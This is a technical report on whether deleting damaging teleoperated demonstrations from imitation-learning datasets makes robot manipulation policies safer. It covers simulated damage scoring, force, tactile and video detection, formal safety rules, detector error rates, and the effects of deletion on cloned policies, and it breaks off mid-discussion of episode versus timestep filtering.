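# Removing damaging demonstrations from robot training data, and whether it makes physical robots safer

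## What is a damaging demonstration?

Imitation learning is a way of programming robots by example. A person operates the robot to do a chore while a computer records the sensor readings and the actions the person made the robot take. A learning algorithm then uses the recordings to produce a controller that behaves roughly as the person did. This is now the dominant approach to robot manipulation, which involves grasping and moving things. But if the people who supplied the recordings knocked over glasses or squeezed eggs until they cracked, the robot may do the same. One proposed remedy is to discard those recordings before training.

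### How a robot learns from recordings

Operators usually make the recordings by teleoperation, which means steering the robot from a distance with a handheld controller, a phone or tracked hand movements, often while watching the scene on a screen or in a headset. One recorded attempt at a task is called a demonstration, or episode. It pairs a sequence of observations (camera images, joint positions) with the actions the operator commanded, typically 10 or 20 times a second.

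Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the robot observes into its next actions. The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the operator's action at each recorded moment. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write it as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

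where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action the operator took. In words: of all the policies the network could represent, training looks for the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Every recorded moment carries the same weight, and the formula has no term for what happened to the objects.

Most current policies take one observation and output a chunk of the next $k$ actions, and the robot executes some or all of the chunk before it uses a fresh observation. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot policy since 2023 works this way. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of ten actions lasts half a second, and a robot that executes the whole chunk will keep pushing for that long even if the glass in front of it has begun to tip.

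The largest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. According to *PRISM* (2026), developers build them by taking an existing model of images and text and training it on web data together with demonstrations from many robots, tasks and environments. VLAs have become the default starting point for new manipulation policies, so a bad recording in a shared dataset can affect robots whose owners have never seen it.

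### Four ways an episode can go

One task in *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a simulated household benchmark, is to put a cereal box on a shelf that already holds a wine bottle and a wineglass. In a clean success, the operator might slide the box into the free end of the shelf without moving anything else. In a clumsy success, the operator might fumble the grip twice, swing the arm out over the room and back, and get the box onto the shelf after a minute with everything intact. In a damaging success, the box also ends up on the shelf, but it pushes the wineglass off the edge on the way. In a failure, the box ends up on the floor.

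A damaging demonstration is any episode in which an object or the robot is damaged or a person is hurt, whether or not the operator finished the chore. Some failures qualify, such as dropping an egg, while others, such as dropping a cushion, do not. Damaging failures are easier to deal with than damaging successes because researchers commonly train only on successful demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues, for example, assume a dataset of successful, though not necessarily optimal, behaviour, and the benchmark they use most supplies 50 successful human demonstrations for each task.

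Filtering by success label does not remove demonstrations that complete the task but cause damage, because the label usually records only where things are at the end. In a simulated task that Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) use in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, the operator succeeds by putting a mug in a box so that its centre lies inside the box, above the floor and below the top of the walls. The trial fails if the mug falls off the table or strays too far, or if time runs out. How hard the mug landed and what the hand struck on the way do not affect the result. That is a reasonable test for their purpose, which was to study how the picture of the robot hand affects the operator. Balaji and colleagues observe that manipulation benchmarks typically define success solely by whether the robot reached the goal. When they added automatic damage scoring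 to a countertop-wiping task, a policy that had learned from unsorted data finished the job every time, but without damage only 35% of the time.

Sorting episodes by tidiness does not obviously help to remove damaging demonstrations, and it might favour them. *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) characterises high-quality data as uniform, short trajectories. But an operator moving a box can produce a short trajectory by shoving a wineglass aside instead of steering around it. A curator who ranked episodes by duration would keep that episode, even if the glass broke, and discard a slower, clumsier one that did no damage.

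### How damage gets into the data

Inexperience is the most obvious source of damaging demonstrations. In the mug task, six novices who saw the ordinary view of the robot hand succeeded in 53.3% of their trials, while four experts with the same view succeeded in 90.0%. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found large differences between novices, and they expect imitation learning to rely increasingly on novices. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that novices move more slowly, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations. These findings make damage seem more likely when novices give demonstrations, but none of them measures breakages.

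The evidence on force is more directly relevant. People operating a robot can often see an object but not feel it. In *Prometheus* (Satsevich, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2025), 15 volunteers moved an egg with a real robot arm, and they squeezed 35.77% less hard on average when the controller relayed the grip force to their fingers. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that an operator working from headset images alone grips too hard and uses too much force when inserting parts. That operator succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts at assembling gears without force and tactile feedback, and in 93 of 100 with it. *PACE* (2026) compares 162 plug-insertion demonstrations recorded with force feedback to 162 recorded without it, and finds fewer extreme-force outliers in the set with feedback.

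Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *RUMI*, measured how excess force in operators' demonstrations carried over to the policy trained on them. In a simulated packing task, operators put a fragile light bulb or a heavy transformer block into a shipping box. They gripped the bulb at 5.66 newtons on average when a mechanical stop in the handle let them feel contact, and at 18.46 without it. The simulated bulb breaks at 10. The policy trained with feedback demonstrations packed the bulb successfully in 94% of 100 trials, while the policy trained without them exceeded the breaking force in every trial. Removing the stop also changed how the handle commanded the gripper, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of feedback. With the transformer block, operators without feedback gripped too loosely, at 15.83 newtons on average against 22.82 with feedback, but the resulting policy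 still succeeded in 99% of trials, against 97% with feedback. Misjudged force therefore led to failure only with the fragile bulb, and it counted as failure there only because Avdiu and colleagues had added a force limit to the success test, which otherwise checked only whether the object reached the box.

Some damage happens off camera. Balaji and colleagues give the example of a wine bottle that falls behind the furniture and out of the frame. The operator carries on, and anyone who reviews the video later sees a normal episode. Data collectors mostly plan camera coverage around the task, so the cameras can miss damage to other objects, such as a bottle at the other end of the shelf. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), a study of robots working buttons, knobs and wires, includes a guideline that operators keep the parts relevant to the task in view of both wrist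 cameras whenever possible.

The same guidelines tell operators to be efficient and to finish every demonstration except wire insertion within 20 seconds. This is sensible for learning purposes, and *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* is not about breakage, but careful handling takes time. Balaji and colleagues designed most of their benchmark tasks to have both an easy strategy that reaches the goal at some risk of damage, such as slamming a door, and a safer one that takes more care. A time limit gives operators a reason to prefer the easy strategy.

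Finally, large datasets mix the work of many people. In an early example, Stanford's *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, 54 remote operators recorded 2,114 demonstrations on three robot arms in one week. One reviewer would need nearly three working weeks to watch all 111 hours at normal speed. Stanford AI Lab has also released datasets that deliberately pool demonstrations from operators it grades as "worse", "okay" and "better". Even BridgeData V2, which pools more than 60,000 trajectories, still contains suboptimal ones, as *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* notes.

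### What lay users get wrong: the Layman study

*Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) is the most direct study of ordinary people's mistakes. Sojib and Begum had 15 people with no previous exposure to robotics steer a robot by tilting and turning an Android phone. The resulting dataset, Layman V1.0, contains 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks. Three were simulated: lifting a block, moving a can to a bin, and fitting a square nut over a peg. The other two, closing a drawer and moving a spoon from its holder into a coffee cup, used a real Sawyer arm.

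Users made two kinds of genuine error. In a wandering success, the user struggles with the controls and moves the robot to places irrelevant to the task, but eventually completes it. One user knocked the spoon holder out of position and still got the spoon into the cup. In a genuine failure, the user wanders and never finishes, or does nearly everything right and fails at the last step. For comparison, Sojib and Begum added staged failures, such as picking up the spoon efficiently and then deliberately throwing it on the table.

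To find the bad episodes without anyone labelling them, they gave each demonstration $D_i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and trained a policy and the weights together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w} \sum_i w_i \, \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \left(\pi_\theta(s) - a\right)^2, \qquad \sum_i w_i = m\,|D|$$

The inner sum measures how badly the policy predicts the actions in one episode. The constraint forces the weights to add up to a fixed share $m$ of the dataset (80% in the main tests), so the optimiser cannot set them all to zero. It does best by giving weight to episodes that agree with one another. A further term penalises episodes whose path through the task is unusual. At the end, the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and removes the episodes with weight 0. It assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones, and that correct demonstrations resemble each other while incorrect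 ones go wrong in different ways.

Sojib and Begum replaced a fifth of each set of expert demonstrations with bad episodes, then trained a standard policy on each set before and after removal. These are the results for genuine failures.

| Task | Success, expert data only | Success, one fifth bad | Success after removal | Bad episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift block (simulated) | 99% | 71% | 90% | 1 of 20 |
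| Move can (simulated) | 69% | 59% | 67% | 4 of 30 |
| Fit square nut (simulated) | 57% | 23% | 52% | 7 of 20 |
| Close drawer (real) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 of 14 |
| Move spoon (real) | 100% | 20% | 100% | 1 of 20 |

Wandering successes harmed the policy about as much as failures did, but an ordinary success label would have kept them in the data. When they replaced a fifth of the data, the drawer policy's success rate fell from 100% to 20% and the spoon policy's fell from 100% to 0%.

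The recovery on the real arm is striking but calls for some caution. The simulated figures are averages over 150 trials, while the real-robot figures are all multiples of a tenth, which suggests far fewer trials. Experts also recorded the good demonstrations (the first author did so for four of the five tasks), so these were unusually consistent and lay users' errors stood out. In a dataset recorded entirely by lay users, the good demonstrations would vary more and errors would stand out less.

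A bigger limitation for this report is that the study measures task success and the method detects inconsistency, rather than damage. The opening pages of Sojib and Begum describe slammed refrigerator doors and dropped objects that break, but nobody scored the episodes for harm before or after removal. A damaging habit can also be consistent across operators. If most operators grip the bulb at 18 newtons because they cannot feel it, a filter based on agreement would keep their demonstrations and, if anything, discard those of the one gentle operator.

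Deleting demonstrations can also remove useful data. Sojib and Begum point out that in an earlier dataset, the inefficient but successful episodes made the policy more robust because they covered more situations. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025) add in a follow-up poster, *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning*, that removing a whole failed episode also discards any useful segments it contained.

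Deleting the damaging episodes does not guarantee that a physical robot will do less damage, because a policy can do harm that nobody demonstrated. Satsevich and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of lifting a tomato, all collected with their force-feedback controller and all ending in a successful lift. The policy that received the gripper's position but no force reading squeezed the tomato permanently out of shape in 2 of 10 trials.

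## How can damage in a recorded episode be detected?

How hard it is to find a damaging demonstration depends mostly on whether the operator recorded it in a simulator or on a physical robot. A simulator calculates the contact forces on every object, including objects that no camera shows, so a program can turn those forces into a damage score. A physical robot stores only what its cameras and sensors pick up, and people or software have to work out from that whether anything broke.

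### DamageSim: a damage score inside the simulator

Balaji and colleagues wrote such a program, DamageSim, as the damage model of *OOPSIEVERSE*. It runs as an add-on to two household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, which use different physics engines. The robot and each tracked object have a health score that starts at 100 (intact) and can only decrease, to a minimum of 0 (destroyed). An object made of several rigid parts, such as a cabinet with a door, has a score for each part, and its overall health is the lowest of those scores.

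Mechanical damage comes from contact forces. At every physics step $t$, DamageSim reads from the simulator all the contact forces $\mathbf{f}_k$ on a part and the direction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ in which that part is accelerating. It splits each force into a piece along that direction and a piece across it, and adds up the sizes of the pieces:

$$F_{\parallel}(t) = \sum_k \left\| (\mathbf{f}_k \cdot \hat{\mathbf{a}})\,\hat{\mathbf{a}} \right\|, \qquad F_{\perp}(t) = \sum_k \left\| \mathbf{f}_k - (\mathbf{f}_k \cdot \hat{\mathbf{a}})\,\hat{\mathbf{a}} \right\|$$

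The force along the acceleration stands for impacts. When a glass hits the floor, the floor's push and the glass's sudden deceleration point the same way. The force across the acceleration stands for squeezing, bending and pressing, where large forces act on something that hardly moves. DamageSim then combines the two into one load, using weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the user sets for each object:

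$$\varepsilon(t) = \alpha F_{\parallel}(t) + \beta F_{\perp}(t)$$

Only load above a threshold $\mathcal{E}$ does any damage. A rate $\Lambda$ converts the excess into lost health:

$$d_{\text{mech}}(t) = \Lambda \max\big(\varepsilon(t) - \mathcal{E},\, 0\big), \qquad h(t) = h(t-1) - \sum_k d_k(t)$$

where the last sum runs over mechanical, thermal and fluid damage.

The formula adds the sizes of the forces, so forces in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose two fingers press on a wineglass from opposite sides with 16 newtons each. The net force is zero, but the fingers contribute 32 newtons to the sums. If the formula used the net force, it would not detect crushing.

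These are some of the values Balaji and colleagues used. The last column, calculated from the rate, shows how far the load must exceed the threshold to take an object from 100 to 0 in one step.

| Object | $\alpha$ (along) | $\beta$ (across) | Threshold $\mathcal{E}$ | Rate $\Lambda$ | Excess that destroys it in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
| Beer bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 1 |
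| Wine bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1.0 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 100 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 | 500 |

For example, a wineglass with 10 newtons acting along its acceleration and 12 across it has a load of 1.0 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16. This is 1 over the threshold of 15, so the damage is 100 × 1 = 100, enough to destroy an intact glass in one step. A load of 14.9 would do no damage, however long it lasted.

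For fragile objects, the rule is almost a plain force limit. The wineglass goes from full health to zero as the load rises from 15 to 16, and at 15.05 it has already lost the 5 points that Balaji and colleagues allow before they count an episode as damaging. Filtering therefore depends mainly on setting the threshold correctly.

The robot behaves differently. Suppose an operator leans the arm on a worktop so that 80 newtons act perpendicular to its acceleration and almost no force acts parallel to it. The load is about 80, the excess is 10, and the robot loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points per step. It drops below 95 after three steps and reaches 0 after 50.

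The formula doesn't include time, so how long 50 steps last depends on how many steps the simulator takes per second. At 60 steps per second, the push would destroy the robot after 0.83 seconds, and at 240 it would do so after 0.21 seconds. Balaji and colleagues list no step length with their parameters, and anyone who reuses the numbers in a simulator with a different step length gets a different damage score for the same push. Stating the damage rate per second and multiplying it by the step length would fix this for steady forces. The number of steps hardly matters for the wineglass, because one is enough, although the peak force that a simulator calculates for an impact can itself depend on the step length.

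A perfectly still object also has no direction of acceleration, so the formula does not determine how to split a steady squeeze into force along the acceleration and force across it. In a simulator, tiny jitters could decide the split. The split changes how much force the wineglass tolerates, from 15 newtons if all of the force counts as along the acceleration to 30 if all of it counts as across.

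Heat and liquid follow the same pattern of a threshold and a rate, but only in OmniGibson, because DamageSim needs a simulator that tracks temperatures and fluids. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature lies outside a tolerated range:

$$d_{\text{therm}} = \Lambda_{\text{therm}} \big[\max(T - \mathcal{T}_{\text{hot}}, 0) + \max(\mathcal{T}_{\text{cold}} - T, 0)\big]$$

The robot's range runs from −20 to 40 degrees with a rate of 1, so at 45 degrees it loses 5 points a step. For liquids, DamageSim counts the simulated droplets $c$ touching a part:

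$$d_{\text{fluid}} = \Lambda_{\text{fluid}} \max(c - C_{\text{fluid}}, 0)$$

A laptop tolerates 20 droplets and then loses 5 points per step for each extra one, so 40 droplets destroy it at once.

DamageSim can also score an episode after the operator has finished. The documentation from RobIn Lab, the Texas group that maintains the software, describes replaying recorded episodes and computing safety measures for each object. Each loss of health is linked to an object and a step, so a curator can see what was damaged and when.

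### How far to trust the health score

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate cracking, burning and the movement of liquids, and that someone has to enter the parameters by hand. They argue that the approximations are good enough to separate safe handling from unsafe handling, which doesn't require an accurate model of glass. For a new object, a user can copy the parameters from a similar one and adjust them slightly. They also expect that language models could supply common-sense values for many of the parameters.

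Their evidence that the approximations suffice is that policies trained with the score behaved more safely. That evidence is useful, but they did not test whether real wineglasses break at a load near 15.

Some of the numbers look arbitrary. The beer bottle has the same four values as the wineglass, while the wine bottle's threshold is more than three times higher. The weight given to forces along the robot's acceleration is only 0.01, so a collision that stopped the arm abruptly would have to reach 7,000 newtons before that force alone reduced the robot's health. An operator who regularly banged the arm into the table could produce episodes that a filter would pass as harmless to the robot.

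The score can still be used to filter episodes, because a filter only needs to put each episode on the correct side of a cut-off, and the scores for setting a glass down and knocking it onto the floor are far apart. I expect the parameters to matter most for firm grips and light knocks, where ordinary handling comes close to the cut-off.

 The same parameters matter much less when a bottle falls off a shelf.

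### What force and touch sensors can record on a real robot

Recordings from real robots contain no health score and often no force measurements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine signals that simulators provide automatically and describes what a physical robot would need to measure them. Three can be measured with equipment that ordinary robot arms already have, five need calibrated sensors, and one needs instruments outside the robot.

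A force-torque sensor in the wrist measures the pushes and twists that reach the gripper, including those from a held box scraping along a shelf. Its readings are usable only after someone calibrates the sensor and subtracts the effects of the weight and inertia of whatever the gripper is holding. To detect knocks further up the arm, software can compare the torque measured at each joint with the torque the movement should have required, and attribute the difference to contact. Arms without joint-torque sensing need a touch-sensitive skin or sensors built into the furniture to detect these knocks.

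A wrist force sensor does not measure how hard the fingers squeeze, because the two fingers push in opposite directions and their forces cancel before they reach the wrist. Detecting a crushed egg requires tactile sensors in the fingertips, or at least a measurement of the gripper's force.

Robot-mounted sensors also miss contacts between two objects when the robot is holding neither, which is a serious gap for the household accidents discussed so far. When a cereal box nudges a wineglass off a shelf, the nudge may take only a newton or two. The glass breaks when it hits the floor, and no sensor on the robot measures the force of that impact. Detecting it requires cameras or a tracking system that follows the glass.

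A dataset that stores one force reading per camera frame could miss the peak of an impact. In simulated trials, Fan and colleagues found that excessive forces typically lasted one control step on tabletop tasks and four on kitchen tasks, at most 200 milliseconds. Objects the robot had pushed out of place stayed there for 42 to 47 steps, so the displacement would remain visible for seconds. Fan and colleagues present their list as an analysis of what measurement would require, and leave a test with calibrated force sensors to future work.

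### Judging damage from video

Most existing recordings include video, and the simplest way to detect damage is to have a person watch it. Fan and colleagues tested this with a low-cost SO-101 arm that had no usable force sensing. A trained policy made 40 attempts to put groceries in a box, and one of the researchers labelled each attempt using video from the front and wrist cameras. The policy moved an object other than the target in 5 of the 40 attempts, and the target slipped or fell early in 6 of the 28 attempts that lifted it. Four of the 26 successful attempts included such a slip or fall. Only one person labelled each video, and only once, so there is no estimate of how often the labels were wrong.

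In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) measured how accurately three AI models that interpret images could detect collisions. They simulated episodes in which a mobile robot shares rooms with a person, and took the correct answers from the simulator's contact records. The models classified 450 short clips, each consisting of three moments from an episode, as safe operation, a collision with the surroundings or a collision with the person. One human expert judged the same clips, seeing some from two cameras and the rest from four.

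The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a judge misses real cases or raises false alarms. The overall score averages the scores for the three answers.

| Judge | Overall, two cameras | Overall, four cameras | Collisions with surroundings, two cameras | Collisions with surroundings, four cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 56.2 | 34.7 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 51.2 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
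| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 39.8 | 39.5 |
| Human expert | 58.3 | 74.1 | 34.2 | 60.2 |

Collisions with the surroundings were the hardest to recognise. The models identified only 21% of them, averaged across models and kinds of image. The expert also struggled with only two cameras, because neither showed the robot's whole body and light contact left no visible trace. The expert did much better with the two outside cameras added, but saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Depth images did not reliably help the models.

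Simulated images might be part of the problem, so Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot moving among people. The task was to classify whether the robot was within a metre of someone, and the model was right 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The recordings contained no collisions, so they test how well the model estimates distance more than how well it detects contact.

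Finding damage in a demonstration should be easier in one respect than judging three frames of a robot passing a doorway, because a reviewer can watch the whole episode and a smashed glass is still smashed at the end. Newer models may also do better. But the results give good reason to doubt that a model can detect a strained joint, a hairline crack or a hard knock that left no mark just from video.

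### Safety rules checked over time

Once a recording contains measurements, a curator still has to decide which measurements count as damage. One approach is to write each requirement as a formal rule about the whole episode and let a program check it. Fan and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Their force rule is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\; \big(s(t) < 200 \text{ N}\big)$$

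where $s(t)$ is the largest contact force at time $t$ and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from the start to the end". The program also computes a margin, which for this rule is the smallest value of $200 - s(t)$ during the episode. A peak of 201 newtons gives a margin of −1 and a peak of 500 gives −300, so a curator can tell a marginal case from a violent one.

Other rules limit how far a bystander object moves (5 millimetres), how far a held object tilts (15 degrees) and how far it slips in the grip (2 centimetres). Putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it by about 60 degrees, so the program drops the tilt rule for that task.

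*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines rules about the order of events. Under one rule, a robot that has touched something contaminated must not touch a clean surface until it has been through a cleaning step. Under another, every released object must eventually come to rest. Neither rule can be expressed as a force limit. *SafeManip* reads the events from the simulator's internal state, but a real robot would need a perception system to recognise when something is contaminated or has settled, and that system's mistakes would carry over into the verdict.

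Checking rules takes little computing time. When Fan and colleagues added a new limit on twisting forces, one processor core rescored 600 stored episodes in 1.3 seconds. This was possible only because the simulator had already saved the twisting force, which is a reason for data collectors to store more signals than they currently need. Choosing the limit was the difficult part. They had borrowed it from the arm's joint specifications, decided that it had no sound justification for contact with objects, and left the rule out of their scores.

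The 200-newton limit has a similar weakness if the concern is breakage. It is more than 13 times DamageSim's threshold for a wineglass and 20 times the breaking force of the simulated light bulb that Avdiu and colleagues used. Fan and colleagues offer a 50-newton limit for fragile objects, but the wineglass and the bulb could both break without exceeding it. Rules can also flag too many episodes. In one simulated kitchen task, taking an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful trial by every policy broke at least one rule. If every demonstration of that task also broke a rule, a filter would delete them all. The cause might be careless policies, a task that can't be done without contact, or a badly chosen limit, and the violation rate alone doesn't show which.

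### Contact limits for people

For contact with people, at least, published safety standards can guide where to set the threshold. Fan and colleagues took their 200-newton limit, as a rough proxy, from ISO/TS 15066, which covered robots that work alongside people. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed those requirements.

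IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that part 2 of the new edition limits both force and pressure. Force limits usually matter for broad contact, such as a padded arm bumping into someone, and pressure limits matter for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. A push that would be harmless from a flat palm can injure someone if it comes from the corner of a metal tray. The standard also distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that pushes it away. Fan and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 sets limits twice as high for brief contact that the person can move away from as for clamping.

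To apply these limits to recorded demonstrations, a curator would therefore need to know the force, the shape of the surface and whether the person could move away. A typical recording contains none of these directly. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to measure such contacts with dedicated force and pressure instruments, which suits testing a finished robot better than searching old videos. The limits also concern injury to people, so they can't be used to decide how hard a robot may grip a glass.

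### What detector errors leave in the data

Suppose a dataset has 100 episodes, 40 of them damaging. A detector misses 10% of the damaging episodes and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. (These numbers are invented.) It catches 36 damaging episodes and misses 4. It also flags 6 of the 60 clean episodes, leaving 54. The filtered dataset has 58 episodes, of which 4, or 6.9%, are damaging. In general, if a share $p$ of the episodes is damaging, the detector misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the damaging share after filtering is

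$$p' = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Reducing the share of damaging episodes from 40% to 6.9% is a large improvement, but the same detector looks less attractive when damage is rare. If 50 of 1,000 episodes are damaging, it deletes 140 episodes, 95 of them clean, and leaves 5 damaging episodes among the remaining 860, or 0.6%.

A weak detector can fail to lower the share of damaging episodes. The models that Wang and colleagues tested recognised about 21% of collisions with the surroundings and correctly passed a little under 80% of safe clips. At those rates, filtering the first dataset would remove 22 episodes and leave 78, of which about 32, still roughly 40%, would be damaging. This estimate somewhat understates the models' usefulness as filters, because it counts a collision as missed even if the model labelled it a collision with the person, and a filter would have deleted that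 clip anyway.

The calculation also assumes that misses are spread evenly over all kinds of damage, which is optimistic. A video reviewer will tend to miss damage behind the furniture, and a wrist sensor will miss every glass that breaks on the floor. The 4 damaging episodes left among the 58 might then all show the same damaging behavior, which the policy could learn. Checking the filtered dataset with the same detector will find no damage, so the curator needs a different method, such as having a person inspect the objects after a random sample of episodes.

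## What does deleting damaging episodes change in the learned policy?

Deleting episodes changes the recordings and leaves the training method alone. The behaviour cloning objective can be written as two sums, one over the clean episodes and one over the damaging ones:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_{(o,a)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \log \pi(a \mid o) \;+ \sum_{(o,a)\,\in\,\text{damaging}} \log \pi(a \mid o) \Big]$$

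Deletion removes the second sum without replacing it. The new policy has no damaging episodes to imitate, but its training does not penalize breaking a glass or include examples marked as something to avoid.

### Where clean and damaging episodes overlap

Suppose there are only a few distinct situations and actions, so that they can be counted. The policy that maximises the objective then reproduces the frequencies in the recordings. If $n_c$ counts moments from clean episodes and $n_d$ counts moments from damaging ones, the probability of action $a$ in situation $o$ is

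$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \frac{n_c(o,a) + n_d(o,a)}{n_c(o) + n_d(o)} \quad\text{before deletion, and}\quad \frac{n_c(o,a)}{n_c(o)} \quad\text{after it.}$$

In an invented example, ten operators each put a cereal box on a shelf that has a wineglass at the left end and free space at the right. Six operators steer right, while four steer left and push the glass off. A policy trained on all ten episodes steers left 40% of the time from the shared starting position. If a curator deletes the four damaging episodes before training, the policy steers right every time.

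This policy has learned where to put the box, but not that glass breaks. If someone moves the wineglass to the right end, the policy may still steer right and push the glass off.

Real robots have a continuous range of actions, so the result also depends on which action distributions the policy can represent. A policy trained with squared error to output a single action averages the two routes and may aim the box at the middle of the shelf. A flow-based policy turns random noise into an action step by step, so it can steer left in some runs and right in others. For the averaging policy, deletion removes examples of the damaging route and also stops them from pulling the safe route towards the glass.

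### Where only the deleted episodes went

In some situations $n_c(o)$ is zero, and the formula for the filtered policy becomes zero divided by zero. In the shelf example, the box touches the wineglass only in the four deleted episodes. If a robot trained on the remaining episodes pushes the box against the glass, perhaps because the shelf stands a few centimetres further left than usual, those episodes don't determine what it should do next. The network still outputs an action, extrapolated from situations that look similar. The robot might keep pushing forward, as it would against the back of an empty shelf.

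Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention these extrapolation errors as a general difficulty of learning from stored data. The deleted episodes might not have helped, since in this position they show an operator pushing the glass. They would help if the operator noticed the contact and backed away, and losing such recoveries is a real disadvantage of deletion.

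Deletion can also remove whole layouts from the dataset. Suppose the wineglass stood on the right in a few recordings, and the operators broke it in all of them. The filter then deletes them all, and the policy has to extrapolate as soon as it starts a task with that layout. Curators can check for this with little effort by comparing the starting positions in the dataset before and after deletion.

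### Why damage can be more common than in the data

In the shelf example, the policy damages things as often as its demonstrators did. Balaji and colleagues report a case where the policy was unsafe much more often than its demonstrations. They recorded 50 demonstrations of moving a glass of water near a laptop, 25 safe and 25 unsafe, and cloned a policy from all of them. The policy completed the task in every run, but only 20% of runs were safe.

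Repeated chances to go wrong could produce a gap like this. Suppose a run has $m$ points at which the policy might take the risky action, and takes it with probability $q$ at each, independently. The probability of at least one risky action is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

If a run has an even chance of becoming unsafe at each risky point, it will be unsafe 50% of the time with one such point, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. The observed 80% lies between the last two figures. Ten points with a 15% risk at each would also give about 80%. These calculations are only illustrative, because Balaji and colleagues did not investigate why the policy was so unsafe.

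The illustration is plausible because a person typically picks a route at the start and sticks to it. But the water-glass policy received only the current positions of the gripper and the mug, and produced one small movement at a time. Where the safe and unsafe routes passed through the same positions, the policy had no information about which route it had been following and could switch between them.

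Haroon and Fleming (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Certified Safety Curation*. Their setting is a corridor of $T$ steps with a safe and a risky action at each step, where the only information available is the step number. Some demonstrators always act safely, and the rest act safely with a fixed probability at each step. The cloned policy acts safely at each step with the demonstrators' average frequency, $\bar{p}$, so it gets through the corridor without a risky action with probability $\bar{p}^{\,T}$.

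In the simulation, 20% of the demonstrations come from a demonstrator who always acts safely, and each step in the rest has a 70% chance of being safe. The average probability of a safe action is therefore $\bar{p} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$, and the cloned policy acts safely with that probability at every step. In a ten-step corridor, about 22% of the demonstrations would be safe throughout, but only 6% of the cloned policy's runs would be. If a curator keeps only the demonstrations with no risky action, the cloned policy is safe every time.

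Making the risky action rare is much less effective than removing it. If safe actions in the corridor count 20 times as much as risky ones, the risk per step falls from 24% to about 1.6%, but almost every 1,000-step run still includes a risky action. The same arithmetic applies to damaging episodes that a detector misses. In the earlier invented dataset, 4 of the 58 episodes left after filtering were damaging. If a policy faced a separate 6.9% risk at each of ten points in a run, 51% of its runs would be unsafe.

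This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the situation contains no trace of earlier choices. Once the arm in the shelf example has moved left, its position shows which route it is on, and nearby demonstrations all continue left, so there is effectively one choice and the 40% stays at 40%. The corridor also leaves out the extrapolation problem. Every demonstration visits the same ten situations whatever the demonstrator does, so deleting some of them can't open a gap in the data.

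Averaging might also explain the water-glass result. Balaji and colleagues' parameter table describes the policy as a single Gaussian, a bell curve around one preferred movement, although a figure caption calls it a mixture of several Gaussians. A single Gaussian fitted to one route around the laptop and another across it would be centred between them, and the resulting path could cross the laptop's edge.

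Both explanations predict that deleting the 25 unsafe demonstrations would help a great deal, but Balaji and colleagues did not train a policy on the 25 safe ones alone. They continued training the existing policy by trial and error with a penalty for damage, which raised safe completion to 100%. The experiment therefore shows how much harm mixed data can do, but not how much deletion would help.

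### Deleting episodes or deleting moments

In their main imitation experiment, Balaji and colleagues compared two ways to filter demonstrations. Episode filtering deletes a whole episode if the health score of the robot or any tracked object ever falls below 95. Timestep filtering deletes only the timesteps followed by too much damage within the next eight steps, and keeps the rest of the episode. According to the chart's caption, the limit is 5 health points in both cases.

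The window is eight steps long because the policy outputs eight actions at a time. Each training example pairs what the robot observed at one moment with the eight actions that followed, so this window removes the examples whose actions extend into the damage.

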